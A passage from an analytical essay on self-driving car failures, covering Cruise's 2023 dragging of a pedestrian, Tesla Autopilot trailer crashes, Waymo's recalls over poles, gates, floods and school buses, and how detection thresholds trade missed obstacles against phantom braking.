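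By 4.8 seconds before impact, the paths that the software predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either path would conflict with the car's own planned path, but its planning did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian. The car moved slightly to the right within its lane, possibly because of the pedestrian, and kept accelerating. A better camera or classifier would not have helped here, because the software had already predicted both paths.

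### Losing track of a person

Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the pedestrian was tumbling over its bonnet and roof, and the Cruise car's software could no longer track her reliably. About a second and a half before the Cruise car hit her, it began gently accelerating again. Koopman describes it as behaving as if it were "forgetting" that a pedestrian was nearby. The software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the car hit her.

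Uber's software had discarded an object's history whenever it reclassified the object. Cruise's software lost track of the object itself, although six months earlier it had kept the hidden front of a bus in memory. So besides a longer memory, the software needed a measure of how uncertain a remembered position had become.

One way to do this is to mark the whole area that a vanished object could have reached as possibly occupied. Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software estimated her speed at 2.6 miles an hour, or about 1.2 metres per second. A program that assumed she kept moving at that speed might have predicted that she would stay out of the Cruise car's lane for the next two seconds. But a person struck by a car doing 21.7 miles an hour can be carried almost ten metres in one second. An area based on that speed would have covered the Cruise car's lane well before she landed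 in it. The software would have had to register the collision before it could mark that area, and it had no provision for doing so.

Koopman quotes some Cruise staff as calling it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. They may be right about tracking, but the car could have slowed down because someone had just been hit a few feet away, even without knowing exactly where she was. False alarms are also less of a concern here than usual, since pedestrians are rarely struck in the next lane. However, it would be hard to distinguish such an event from the many times a person merely walks close to a car.

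### Whether the car could have avoided her

Cruise wrote in a blog post that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent wrote more cautiously in its summary that the crash "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that reasonable human drivers would probably not have avoided it either. Carrier Management ran a news summary stating that the car "could not have predicted the accident". That goes further than Exponent, which listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

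Koopman replies that, according to Exponent's own analysis, the car would have missed her if the software had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact. The software waited about half a second longer, and the car braked hard only after hitting her.

This figure is less damning than it looks, because she landed in the lane at that same moment, 0.78 seconds before impact. To meet that deadline by reacting to her landing, the software would have had to detect her and command the brakes instantly. Exponent did not calculate the effect of a slightly late response, but its braking times imply a deceleration of about 7.5 metres per second squared. At that rate, if the software had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would still have hit her, but at roughly 11 miles an hour instead of 18.6.

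The case against the car is much stronger if we judge it from the moment the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The Cruise car was then about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her, and it needed about 6.5 metres to stop. Braking at any time in the next two seconds would have avoided her. Exponent said the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan, but that is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure for the stopping distance.

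Exponent's claims about human drivers are better supported. It assumes that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who saw the Nissan hit the pedestrian would have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking, so only the quickest would have braked in time. Exponent adds that some drivers would not have noticed the impact or would have seen no need to react.

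Whether the crash counts as a failure of the machine therefore depends on the standard used to judge it. Koopman complains that Exponent keeps changing that standard, treating the car as better than a human when it accelerates based on its prediction, but excusing it by human reaction times when the prediction no longer protects anyone. Companies promote these cars partly on how fast they react, so it seems reasonable to judge this one by what a computer could have done.

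### A safe stop chosen from a wrong diagnosis

Reaction times do not excuse what happened next. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to perform a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed to make collisions safer.

That manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that a driving system is designed to reach when something has gone wrong. Stanford CIS (2022), in an essay on the SAE definition, explains that the term covers where the vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". Despite the name, this need not be the state with the lowest possible risk, as Koopman points out. The definition requires only a stable stop that makes a crash less likely.

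The best place to stop depends on the circumstances. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples. A car on a fast road with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. FAME's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from a European glossary, lists reasons for stopping that include mechanical breakdown and leaving the operational design domain, the conditions the car is designed to drive in. These examples involve a problem with the car or a departure from those conditions. After a collision, the scene around the car has changed, and the system may not detect how.

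Cruise's software followed a protocol to decide how the car should stop after a collision. The car would stay where it was after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after many others. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists the inputs to this decision as who or what was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. On October 2, the decision depended on the location of the impact.

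To work out that location, the software used the last position where it had tracked the object. By then the pedestrian was so close to the car, and so low, that the bodywork hid most of her from the lidar. Only one leg was in view, bent up and out toward the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the protocol was to pull over in the outermost lane.

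Exponent says the pedestrian landed face down on the road, but Koopman's account differs slightly. One of Cruise's remote operators, who saw video from the car, recalled a "ped flung onto hood of AV", and Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran over her. If Koopman is right, the pedestrian was probably easier to detect than Exponent suggests.

Even after the wrong diagnosis, the car had no reason to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the car's digital map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a valid place to stop. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, and says the car drove on only because both errors occurred.

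How the software classified the pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the protocol treated anything that was not a motor vehicle as if it were a person. Cruise's designers had therefore guarded against the kind of error that contributed to Herzberg's death, but the software still had to locate the person.

When a fixed recovery routine relies on the perception system that has just failed, it may act on a false picture of the scene. The worse the perception error, the more likely this is. A collision also puts objects close to the car or under it, where the sensors are weakest. Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat* explains that lidar typically cannot resolve anything closer than 30 to 50 centimetres, and that cameras at windscreen height cannot see under the car. The software has to infer what is there from earlier observations, which are wrong or missing if it lost track of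 the object before the impact.

Koopman argues that the car should not move until the system has located every nearby person, including anyone who might be underneath. If it can't, it should wait for a human. Exponent concedes that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". A bump would have been enough to make such a driver stop and check, even without knowing what was under the car.

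Cruise changed its software so that the car would stay where it was in these circumstances. Staying still is usually the better choice after hitting someone. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that when one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica at under 6 miles an hour, the child got up and walked to the sidewalk, and the car remained stopped. But staying still can also do harm. In November 2025 a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. A human driver who heard the screams would have rolled off the foot, but the car stayed there until rescuers lifted it, according to the incident report quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

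Cars that stop in traffic can also block streets and hold up emergency crews, and San Francisco officials and the press had criticised Cruise for this before the October crash. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise's engineers to favour pulling over quickly. No single action is safe in every situation, so a machine that cannot identify its situation cannot rely on a default.

Other companies' cars have since had trouble with people and animals right beside or beneath them. In May 2025, a rider on an electric scooter ran into a stopped taxi operated by Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, and fell beside it. The taxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a car that was stationary or barely moving could stop detecting a person lying in certain places alongside it. In San Francisco that October,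 a cat sat under a stopped Waymo for about 25 seconds before the car drove off and killed it, as Mission Local (2025) reported from surveillance video. Waymo had first said the cat darted under the car as it was pulling away.

### What ended the dragging

When the Cruise software could no longer recognise the pedestrian, it still detected that something was in the road ahead, treated it as a possible person, and braked. This rule was sounder than Uber's treatment of unidentified objects, but the car braked too late to reduce the impact speed by more than half a mile an hour.

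A check on the car's wheels made it stop dragging the pedestrian. Her body resisted the car's movement, so the left front wheel spun, and the traction control system responded 3.8 seconds after impact. The left rear wheel had also turned by a different amount from the others, and two seconds later this difference grew large enough for the software to put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, in which it slows to a halt. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

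The software never registered that there was a person under the car. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them. The wheel check succeeded without detecting her because it only compared the car's own wheels with one another. The car still took another three seconds to stop after the check triggered.

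Cruise's cars could also call on remote assistants, who gave advice but did not drive the cars directly. Contractors in Arizona were connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact. One recalled that "You could see and hear the bumps". By then the car was already pulling over, and Cruise had not designed it to wait for their advice. A remote operator can prevent such an error only if the machine pauses long enough for a person to look, which is harder to arrange in a weapon that has seconds to act.

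### An edge case or a gap in the design

Exponent found no failed hardware and no software faults. Koopman calls such shortcomings functional insufficiencies, meaning that the system worked as built but the design did not cover the situation. They were spread across the whole chain:

- The learned prediction of the pedestrian's path across the car's lane was correct.
- Tracking failed when she was thrown into the air. This part of the system probably relied on learned components, but the redactions make it impossible to be sure.
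- Nobody had provided for a collision between two other road users.
- The response to a side impact was a written protocol, and the car followed it.
- The map contained an error.

Brittleness is a fair description of the Cruise failure, because a small difference in what the lidar could detect changed the outcome from an emergency stop to a drive of 20 feet. But the failure fits poorly with the simple account of brittleness, in which a neural network mislabels something new.

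Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case" when he explained why the fleet kept running. "Edge case" fits this crash better than Uber's, because a car rarely throws a pedestrian into the path of another car. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this fault could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

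Cruise's cars had driven only a little over five million miles in total. If its estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5 and 40 percent. That is high enough for the estimate to be plausible, though it may have been optimistic. At the estimated rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would average one such collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

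As with the Uber crash, the event seems less unusual when described more broadly. Cruise's engineers could have asked what would happen if the car pulled over with someone underneath it after a collision, even without foreseeing the Nissan's involvement.

### What Cruise disclosed

The public nearly did not learn that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise first classified the crash as a minor collision, based on a description from its remote assistance centre, although some contractors there had seen what happened. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. When Cruise briefed regulators that day, its staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. Journalists saw a video that did not include the dragging.

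Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which says it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The crash is documented in detail largely because regulators pressed for information and Cruise was trying to regain its permits.

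NHTSA had begun investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision and three in an injury. In all five collisions, the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise's closure. Cruise had said that its updated software would have kept the car still on October 2, but the company never returned to driverless service to test this.

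## Obstacles that were missed, misjudged or imagined

Uber's car and Cruise's car each detected the pedestrian it later hit, and most of what went wrong came after detection. Detection itself can also fail. The system can fail to register a real obstacle, which is a missed detection, or register one that isn't there, which is a false detection. Engineers can usually make one of these errors rarer by accepting more of the other.

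### Where to set the threshold

A detector usually produces a score for how strongly the sensor data suggest an obstacle, and the software brakes when the score passes a threshold. A real obstacle can score low because it is distant, thin or oddly shaped, while a shadow or a cloud of steam can score high. Because the two groups' scores overlap, at any threshold the software will fail to brake for some real obstacles, brake for some false ones, or both.

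The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a fleet's sensors pick up 10,000 doubtful signals in a year, 100 from real obstacles and 9,900 from harmless things.

| Brake at a score of | Real obstacles missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 990 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 |

At the middle setting, the software detects 95 percent of real obstacles and brakes for only 1 percent of harmless signals. But more than half of its stops are still false, because harmless signals are much more common than real obstacles.

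The best setting depends on how much harm each error does. If one miss does as much harm as 50 false stops, the total harm at the three settings, counted in false stops, is 1,040, 349 and 1,005, so the middle setting is best. If an attentive human driver catches nine out of ten of the software's misses, a miss does only as much harm as five false stops on average. The totals then become 995, 124 and 105, and the strictest setting is best. But if that driver stops watching, the harm at the strictest setting goes back up to 1,005, nearly three times the 349 at the middle setting.

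The same reasoning applies to a single decision. If *p* is the probability that an obstacle is real, *M* the harm of hitting it and *F* the harm of stopping for nothing, then braking does less harm on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. If *M* is 50 times *F*, the car should brake whenever *p* is above about 2 percent.

Better sensors or better training can reduce both missed obstacles and false detections. Waiting for more evidence can too, but the car keeps moving while it waits, as it did when Uber's software suppressed braking for one second. A weapon also needs a detection threshold, but the harms differ because a false detection may lead it to attack a person or vehicle it should have left alone.

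### Two trailers in Florida

Tesla's Autopilot is driver assistance, so in both of the following crashes a human driver was supposed to be watching the road.

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was traveling at 74 miles an hour on a highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the side of the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record that the system had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The car gave no warning, and neither it nor the driver braked, although the driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and respond. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

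NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains why the truck did not trigger the brakes. Automatic braking required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera's software classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, so the side of a trailer was not what NHTSA calls a "true" target. The radar was designed to pick out vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the trailer was crossing the car's path. The agency adds that Tesla and its competitors designed their classifiers to avoid braking for false positives.

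Requiring two sensors to agree amounts to a strict threshold. If two hypothetical sensors each catch 95 percent of obstacles, each raise a false alarm for 1 percent of harmless signals, and make independent errors, both will flag about 90 percent of real obstacles and only one harmless signal in 10,000. But a system can do well on average and still fail almost every time on one class of object. At Williston, the sensors' errors were not independent. A crossing trailer had the wrong shape for the camera and the wrong motion for the radar, so the chance that both would flag any such trailer was probably close to zero.

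Crossing trucks were missing from the camera's examples, but they are common on roads, and the industry knew about the gap. A research project sponsored by NHTSA had reported in 2011 that automatic braking could not respond reliably to crossing vehicles, partly because such braking was hard to add without also adding false activations. When NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers after the crash, none said its systems through the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing traffic. In the agency's own track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target. NHTSA found no defect, concluding that the system had performed as designed.

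Almost three years later, on March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The car was traveling at 69 miles an hour just before dawn as a truck pulled out of a farm's driveway at about 11. As in the earlier crash, the trailer sheared off the roof and the driver died. Tesla told investigators that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" and that the camera and radar data never matched, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). "Not consistently" suggests that the camera detected the truck some of the time. If so, requiring the camera and radar to agree may have turned a weak detection into a complete miss, but the NTSB published no scores that could confirm or rule this out.

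Large trucks were common on this road. The five-mile stretch had 34 side roads and driveways, and the farm's security officers estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles went in or out every day. The crash was an edge case only for Autopilot, which Tesla's manual described as designed for limited-access highways without cross traffic. The software still let drivers switch it on wherever it detected adequate lane markings. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla never formally responded. During another investigation, Tesla argued that design-domain limits do not apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where to use it.

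In both crashes the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Autopilot's design, which allowed that inattention, as a contributing factor. In Delray Beach the driver switched on the steering function about ten seconds before impact, and the car sensed no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the car would have given its first warning after about 25 seconds without detecting hands. Tesla had set a strict threshold that made sense only if the driver was attentive, but it did little to keep drivers attentive.

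The trailer crashes involved a learned component that, at Williston, had a gap in its training examples, a written rule that made the gap harder to compensate for, and a company that let people use the system where the gap mattered most. They are reasonable evidence that neural networks are brittle, and better evidence than the Uber crash, even though they involved driver-assistance systems.

Lowering the detection threshold doesn't help much when glare has washed out the camera image. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's newer driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving, after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In these conditions the car needs a second kind of sensor, or it has to detect that its view is obscured and slow down.

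### A pole the car judged harmless

Waymo's cars have no human driver to step in when the software misses an obstacle. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger in Phoenix pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole. The Robot Report put its speed at 8 miles an hour. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and maps of all 672 cars that could drive without a human.

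Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be met for the car to hit the pole. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface. It was in the car's intended path. No other object that the car would have avoided stood nearby. The perception system had given the pole a "low damage score". The report does not describe a failure to detect the pole, which is about as easy a target as lidar gets.

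Waymo has not published how it calculates this score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. Without such an estimate, a driving system would stop for every plastic bag and overhanging twig. In the terms used above, the software may have had *p* almost right, at close to 1, but set *M* far too low. In that case, better pole detection would not fix the error.

The other conditions help explain why the flaw had not shown up sooner. Most utility poles stand behind a kerb, and a car that stays off the kerb will miss the pole whatever score it has assigned. In this alley, though, the poles were level with the road. Kerbs elsewhere had probably hidden the weakness, much as Uber's operators had hidden the weakness of Uber's software by taking over. By June 6, Waymo had updated every car with corrected scoring and maps that included the hard edges. It is unclear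 from the filing whether the bad score came from a learned component, but the missing edge was a mapping error.

### Gates and chains

Waymo's cars also repeatedly hit gates and chains strung across driveways. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven such collisions. Waymo then told the agency about nine more, for a total of 16 in about two years, none with injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars that can drive with nobody at the wheel, but Waymo did not state whether anyone was in the driver's seat in each collision.

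Chains are hard for lidar to detect because they are thin. For example, if a lidar's rows of laser points are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between rows at 50 metres is about 17 centimetres, and a taut chain two centimetres thick can hang between them. Some points will land on the chain as the car gets closer, but a few isolated points can also look like rain, exhaust or a stray branch. Ignoring such points prevents many false stops, but it also means the car will sometimes hit a chain.

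It is unclear whether this is what happened. Waymo attributed the collisions either to how its software detected the barrier or to how it responded afterwards. That explanation covers both misses and misjudgments, and doesn't separate the 16 cases into the two kinds. A gate is much larger than a chain, so at least some of the gate collisions may have been more like the pole collision.

Waymo had identified the problem before NHTSA asked about it and released improved software on November 7, 2024. The company wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, not that it had ended them. The latest collision in the filing happened on December 11, after the release but before the software had reached the whole fleet. Waymo did not state which version that car was running.

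### Water the car did detect

On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless-capable cars because any of them might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road.

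The San Antonio incident was a failure to act on a correct detection. Cummings, writing two months earlier, classes flooded roads with poles and gates as missed detections, but she also points out that lidar cannot sense the depth of water, which may still explain part of the incident. If a car detects water but cannot tell whether it is five centimetres deep or fifty, slowing down is a sensible compromise for a puddle but a bad one for a flood. The fault appeared only on faster roads, so the software may have weighed the danger of stopping in fast traffic against the danger of the water. This is a guess, because Waymo left the cause blank in its filing, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a written rule or a learned planner made the choice.

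Two months later the company recalled its software again because cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software wrongly prioritising other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Here too, it is unclear whether the cars failed to detect the hazard or detected it and responded wrongly.

On the day one of its cars drove into a flooded road, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps to exclude places where a faster road might flood. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) describes these changes as a stopgap while engineers worked on a permanent software fix. On May 11 the regulator, NHTSA, replied in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not yet supplied a remedy and had to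 file an amended report.

Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy since, and in November it was still suspending service because of floods. On November 18 a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. A Waymo on Oak Street stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Several others caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The company suspended its Bay Area service that day. It announced another pause from November 23, when forecasters expected more rain and unusually high tides (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides*, 2026).

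Stopping on Oak Street was the opposite error to driving on in San Antonio, if it was an error at all, and it was certainly less dangerous. Both cars had the difficult task of telling water that a car can cross from water that it can't. Because of the weather limits, Waymo's cars encountered floods less often, but they were no better at judging them, and on November 18 the limits did not keep the cars off flooded streets in time.

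### Braking for nothing

Phantom braking is hard braking for an obstacle that does not exist. A driver behind who isn't expecting it may hit the car. Cummings considers phantom braking the largest problem with self-driving cars. In her 2026 paper on weapons, she divides California's 2023 self-driving crashes into four categories, using crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

| Category | Share of crashes | What happens |
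|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | The car brakes hard and another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | The car fails to anticipate another road user, as in the Cruise crash |
| Missed detections | 10% | The car hits something it did not register |
| Planning mistakes | 7% | The car senses the scene correctly but chooses a bad path, for example around a cyclist |

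She counts false and missed detections as failures of perception, which makes perception responsible for 60 percent of the crashes. She inferred five-sixths of that figure from the pattern of impacts, because crash reports rarely establish what a car's software detected. She writes that about 30 percent of human crashes involve a car being struck from behind, compared with 50 percent for self-driving cars. She attributes these self-driving crashes to braking for things that weren't there, and suggests shadows and low sun as possible causes.

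Phantom braking does happen, and federal regulators were investigating Zoox over it when the truckers' magazine Land Line covered her findings. But it is doubtful whether it explains half of all crashes. Even on her own figures it can hardly explain every rear impact, because self-driving cars would sometimes be hit from behind even if they never braked without cause. Of every 100 crashes in her data, 50 were rear impacts and 50 were of other kinds. If the other kinds had made up their usual 70 percent of crashes, there would have been about 21 rear impacts alongside them, which leaves 29 rear impacts to explain.

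The 29 could fall to zero if self-driving cars cause fewer crashes of their own, because avoiding other kinds of crash raises the share that are rear impacts. Suppose that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and are struck from behind in 30 of them. A self-driving fleet covers the same distance and is struck from behind just as often, but avoids 40 of the other 70 crashes. It will have 60 crashes, and half will be rear impacts, the share that Cummings found, even with no phantom braking.

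Her 30 percent figure for human drivers, though, is close to the usual figure for the share of all US crashes that are rear-end collisions. In each of those collisions one car strikes another, so a typical driver must be the one struck from behind in a smaller share of their crashes. If her baseline is that figure, the gap between people and machines is wider than she claims, which strengthens her argument.

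Crash rates per mile would be more informative than shares, provided that the same events are counted for automated cars and human drivers. In California, companies have to report minor bumps, which human drivers often settle privately. Goodall (2021), a transport researcher in Virginia, found that in 73 percent of California crashes in autonomous mode, the automated car was hit from behind. For a fair human baseline, he used a study that recorded 3,500 volunteers over 33.6 million miles and included minor bumps. He also observed that the rate at which automated cars were struck did not seem to have changed since reporting began in 2015, although developers had kept improving their software. If phantom braking were the main cause, one would expect the rate to fall as detection improved, unless those improvements did not reduce phantom braking. A steady rate is at least as consistent with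 a cause outside the perception system.

A self-driving car can be hit from behind for reasons other than a false alarm, in which it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. A driver looking at a phone may hit it while it waits at a red light. If it stops fully at every stop sign or hesitates before turning, it can surprise a driver who expected it to roll through. It may brake for a real pedestrian whom it wrongly predicts will step into the road, or brake correctly for something the driver behind has not seen. Investigators did not link the 25 rear-end crashes involving Uber's test fleet to false alarms.

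The companies could largely settle the question by publishing, for each rear impact, whether the car was braking, how hard, and for what object. Until they do, her label of "possible" false detections is right, but she goes beyond it when she writes that the cars in this category brake because they detect a non-existent obstacle. If most of the crashes in the category had other causes, perception's share of all the crashes could fall from 60 percent toward 10 percent, and prediction and planning would become the main weakness. That would matter for the argument about weapons, because a weapon is more likely to share a car's object recognition than how it handles junctions.

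Even if Cummings is right about all these crashes, a five-to-one ratio of crashes from false detections to crashes from missed detections would not show that companies have set their thresholds badly. In the invented example, the best setting for a car with no human driver produced 99 false stops and 5 misses. Most rear impacts at city speeds dent a bumper, whereas a miss can kill someone. Crash counts also leave out every phantom stop with nobody close behind, so they measure only how often the software's errors led to a collision.

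## Whether fixing each failure makes the system robust

Companies answered most of the failures described so far with a software update, which often reached every car within weeks. These updates don't always remove a weakness for good, so a crash record may not be mostly a list of problems the cars no longer have. Waymo, for example, found a cause for its cars' failure to stop for school buses, repaired every affected car and reported the repair to regulators, but its cars kept passing stopped buses.

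### A fault that arrived with an upgrade

Texas and other states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a bus with its lights flashing and stop sign out. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left past the stop arm.

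NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The same problem had appeared in Austin, Texas, where school bus cameras record vehicles that pass illegally. The Austin school district counted 19 such passes by Waymos in the first months of the school year. In one case, according to the district's letter quoted by The Robot Report, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

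Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus and then set off again too early. An older feature and a new software release combined to cause this. The feature kept the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. The release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. After that change, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the older feature made it drive on.

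The fault therefore came from an attempt to improve the software, as it had in Cruise's 2023 collision with a city bus. Neither part was obviously wrong by itself. Getting out of a bus's way is courteous in ordinary traffic, and the feature had not caused this behaviour before the new release.

Koopman had suspected a different weakness. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he writes that he would expect end-to-end learning to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules. For instance, a stop sign on the side of a bus means something different from one on a post. He offered this as a topic for the industry to discuss, not as a diagnosis, and Waymo's account suggests another cause. But the company did not say which of the two parts were learned, so a learned component may still have been involved.

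Waymo fixed the fault within 56 days of the first known event, which is fast for a car recall. It dates that event to September 22. Its engineers found the cause in October, and between November 5 and 17 Waymo updated every affected car outside the normal schedule. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, the last on November 14, and to no collisions.

The school district was not satisfied, because five of its 19 cases came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* places those five in November and reports another on December 1. Some of the cars in the November cases may still have been waiting for the update, but the car in the December 1 case cannot have been.

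The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Koopman points out that Waymo also had milder options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking software to avoid buses.

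On December 10, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 cars. The remedy was the update that the cars had already been running since November.

### The wrong answer of January 12

Five weeks later, at about 7:55 on a clear morning, an empty Waymo was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin. An oncoming school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next.

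The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. While the Waymo waited, a fourth car drove past in the lane to its right. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

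Waymo's software kept the car still and referred the matter to a person, as Koopman wanted Cruise's to do after its crash. The person made the mistake, but the design let a single "No" release a car that had stopped for the right reason. Waymo could have required a second opinion, or kept the car in place for as long as its cameras detected flashing red lights.

The NTSB has not yet explained why the remote assistant gave that answer. Investigators would need to establish what the video feed showed and how long the assistant had to look at it. In its December 3 letter, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what part remote assistants play in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped school bus.

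Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers, and none of the five appears to have stopped first. That helps Waymo's case that its cars handle school buses better than people do. Koopman disputes this, and his rough calculation puts Waymo's record at "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers. Both sides need to know what share of encounters with a stopped bus ended in a violation, but that figure is missing. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters for each of its cars.

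Koopman also notes that only 2 percent of the human drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again. The comparison somewhat favors human drivers, because one driver may meet a stopped school bus a few times a month, while Waymo's fleet meets them all over the city every school day and has many more chances to reoffend. Still, a ticket seems to change how most people drive, but Waymo's cars kept offending after a dozen citations.

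### Most incidents came after the fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 cars, nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix.

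Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations for passing them since March. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it, and schools were closed for part of that time. But Austin's buses have cameras, so a long run without citations there would be real evidence of improvement.

The fix may have reduced violations even though most incidents came after it, because the period after the fix was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and roughly 35 weeks of school followed between then and early November 2026. If the number of cars and the quality of reporting stayed the same, the update could have cut the weekly rate of violations by nearly three quarters, and slightly more than half of all incidents would still have come after it.

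Waymo's reply makes this generous reading harder to accept. If violations had almost stopped by the end of March, the later incidents must have fallen within about 15 school weeks. To outnumber the incidents in the nine weeks before the November update, they must have occurred at more than 60 percent of the earlier weekly rate. If so, the update achieved fairly little, and something Waymo did later nearly ended the violations.

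A better estimate would require the actual counts, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's public filing marks the totals as confidential.

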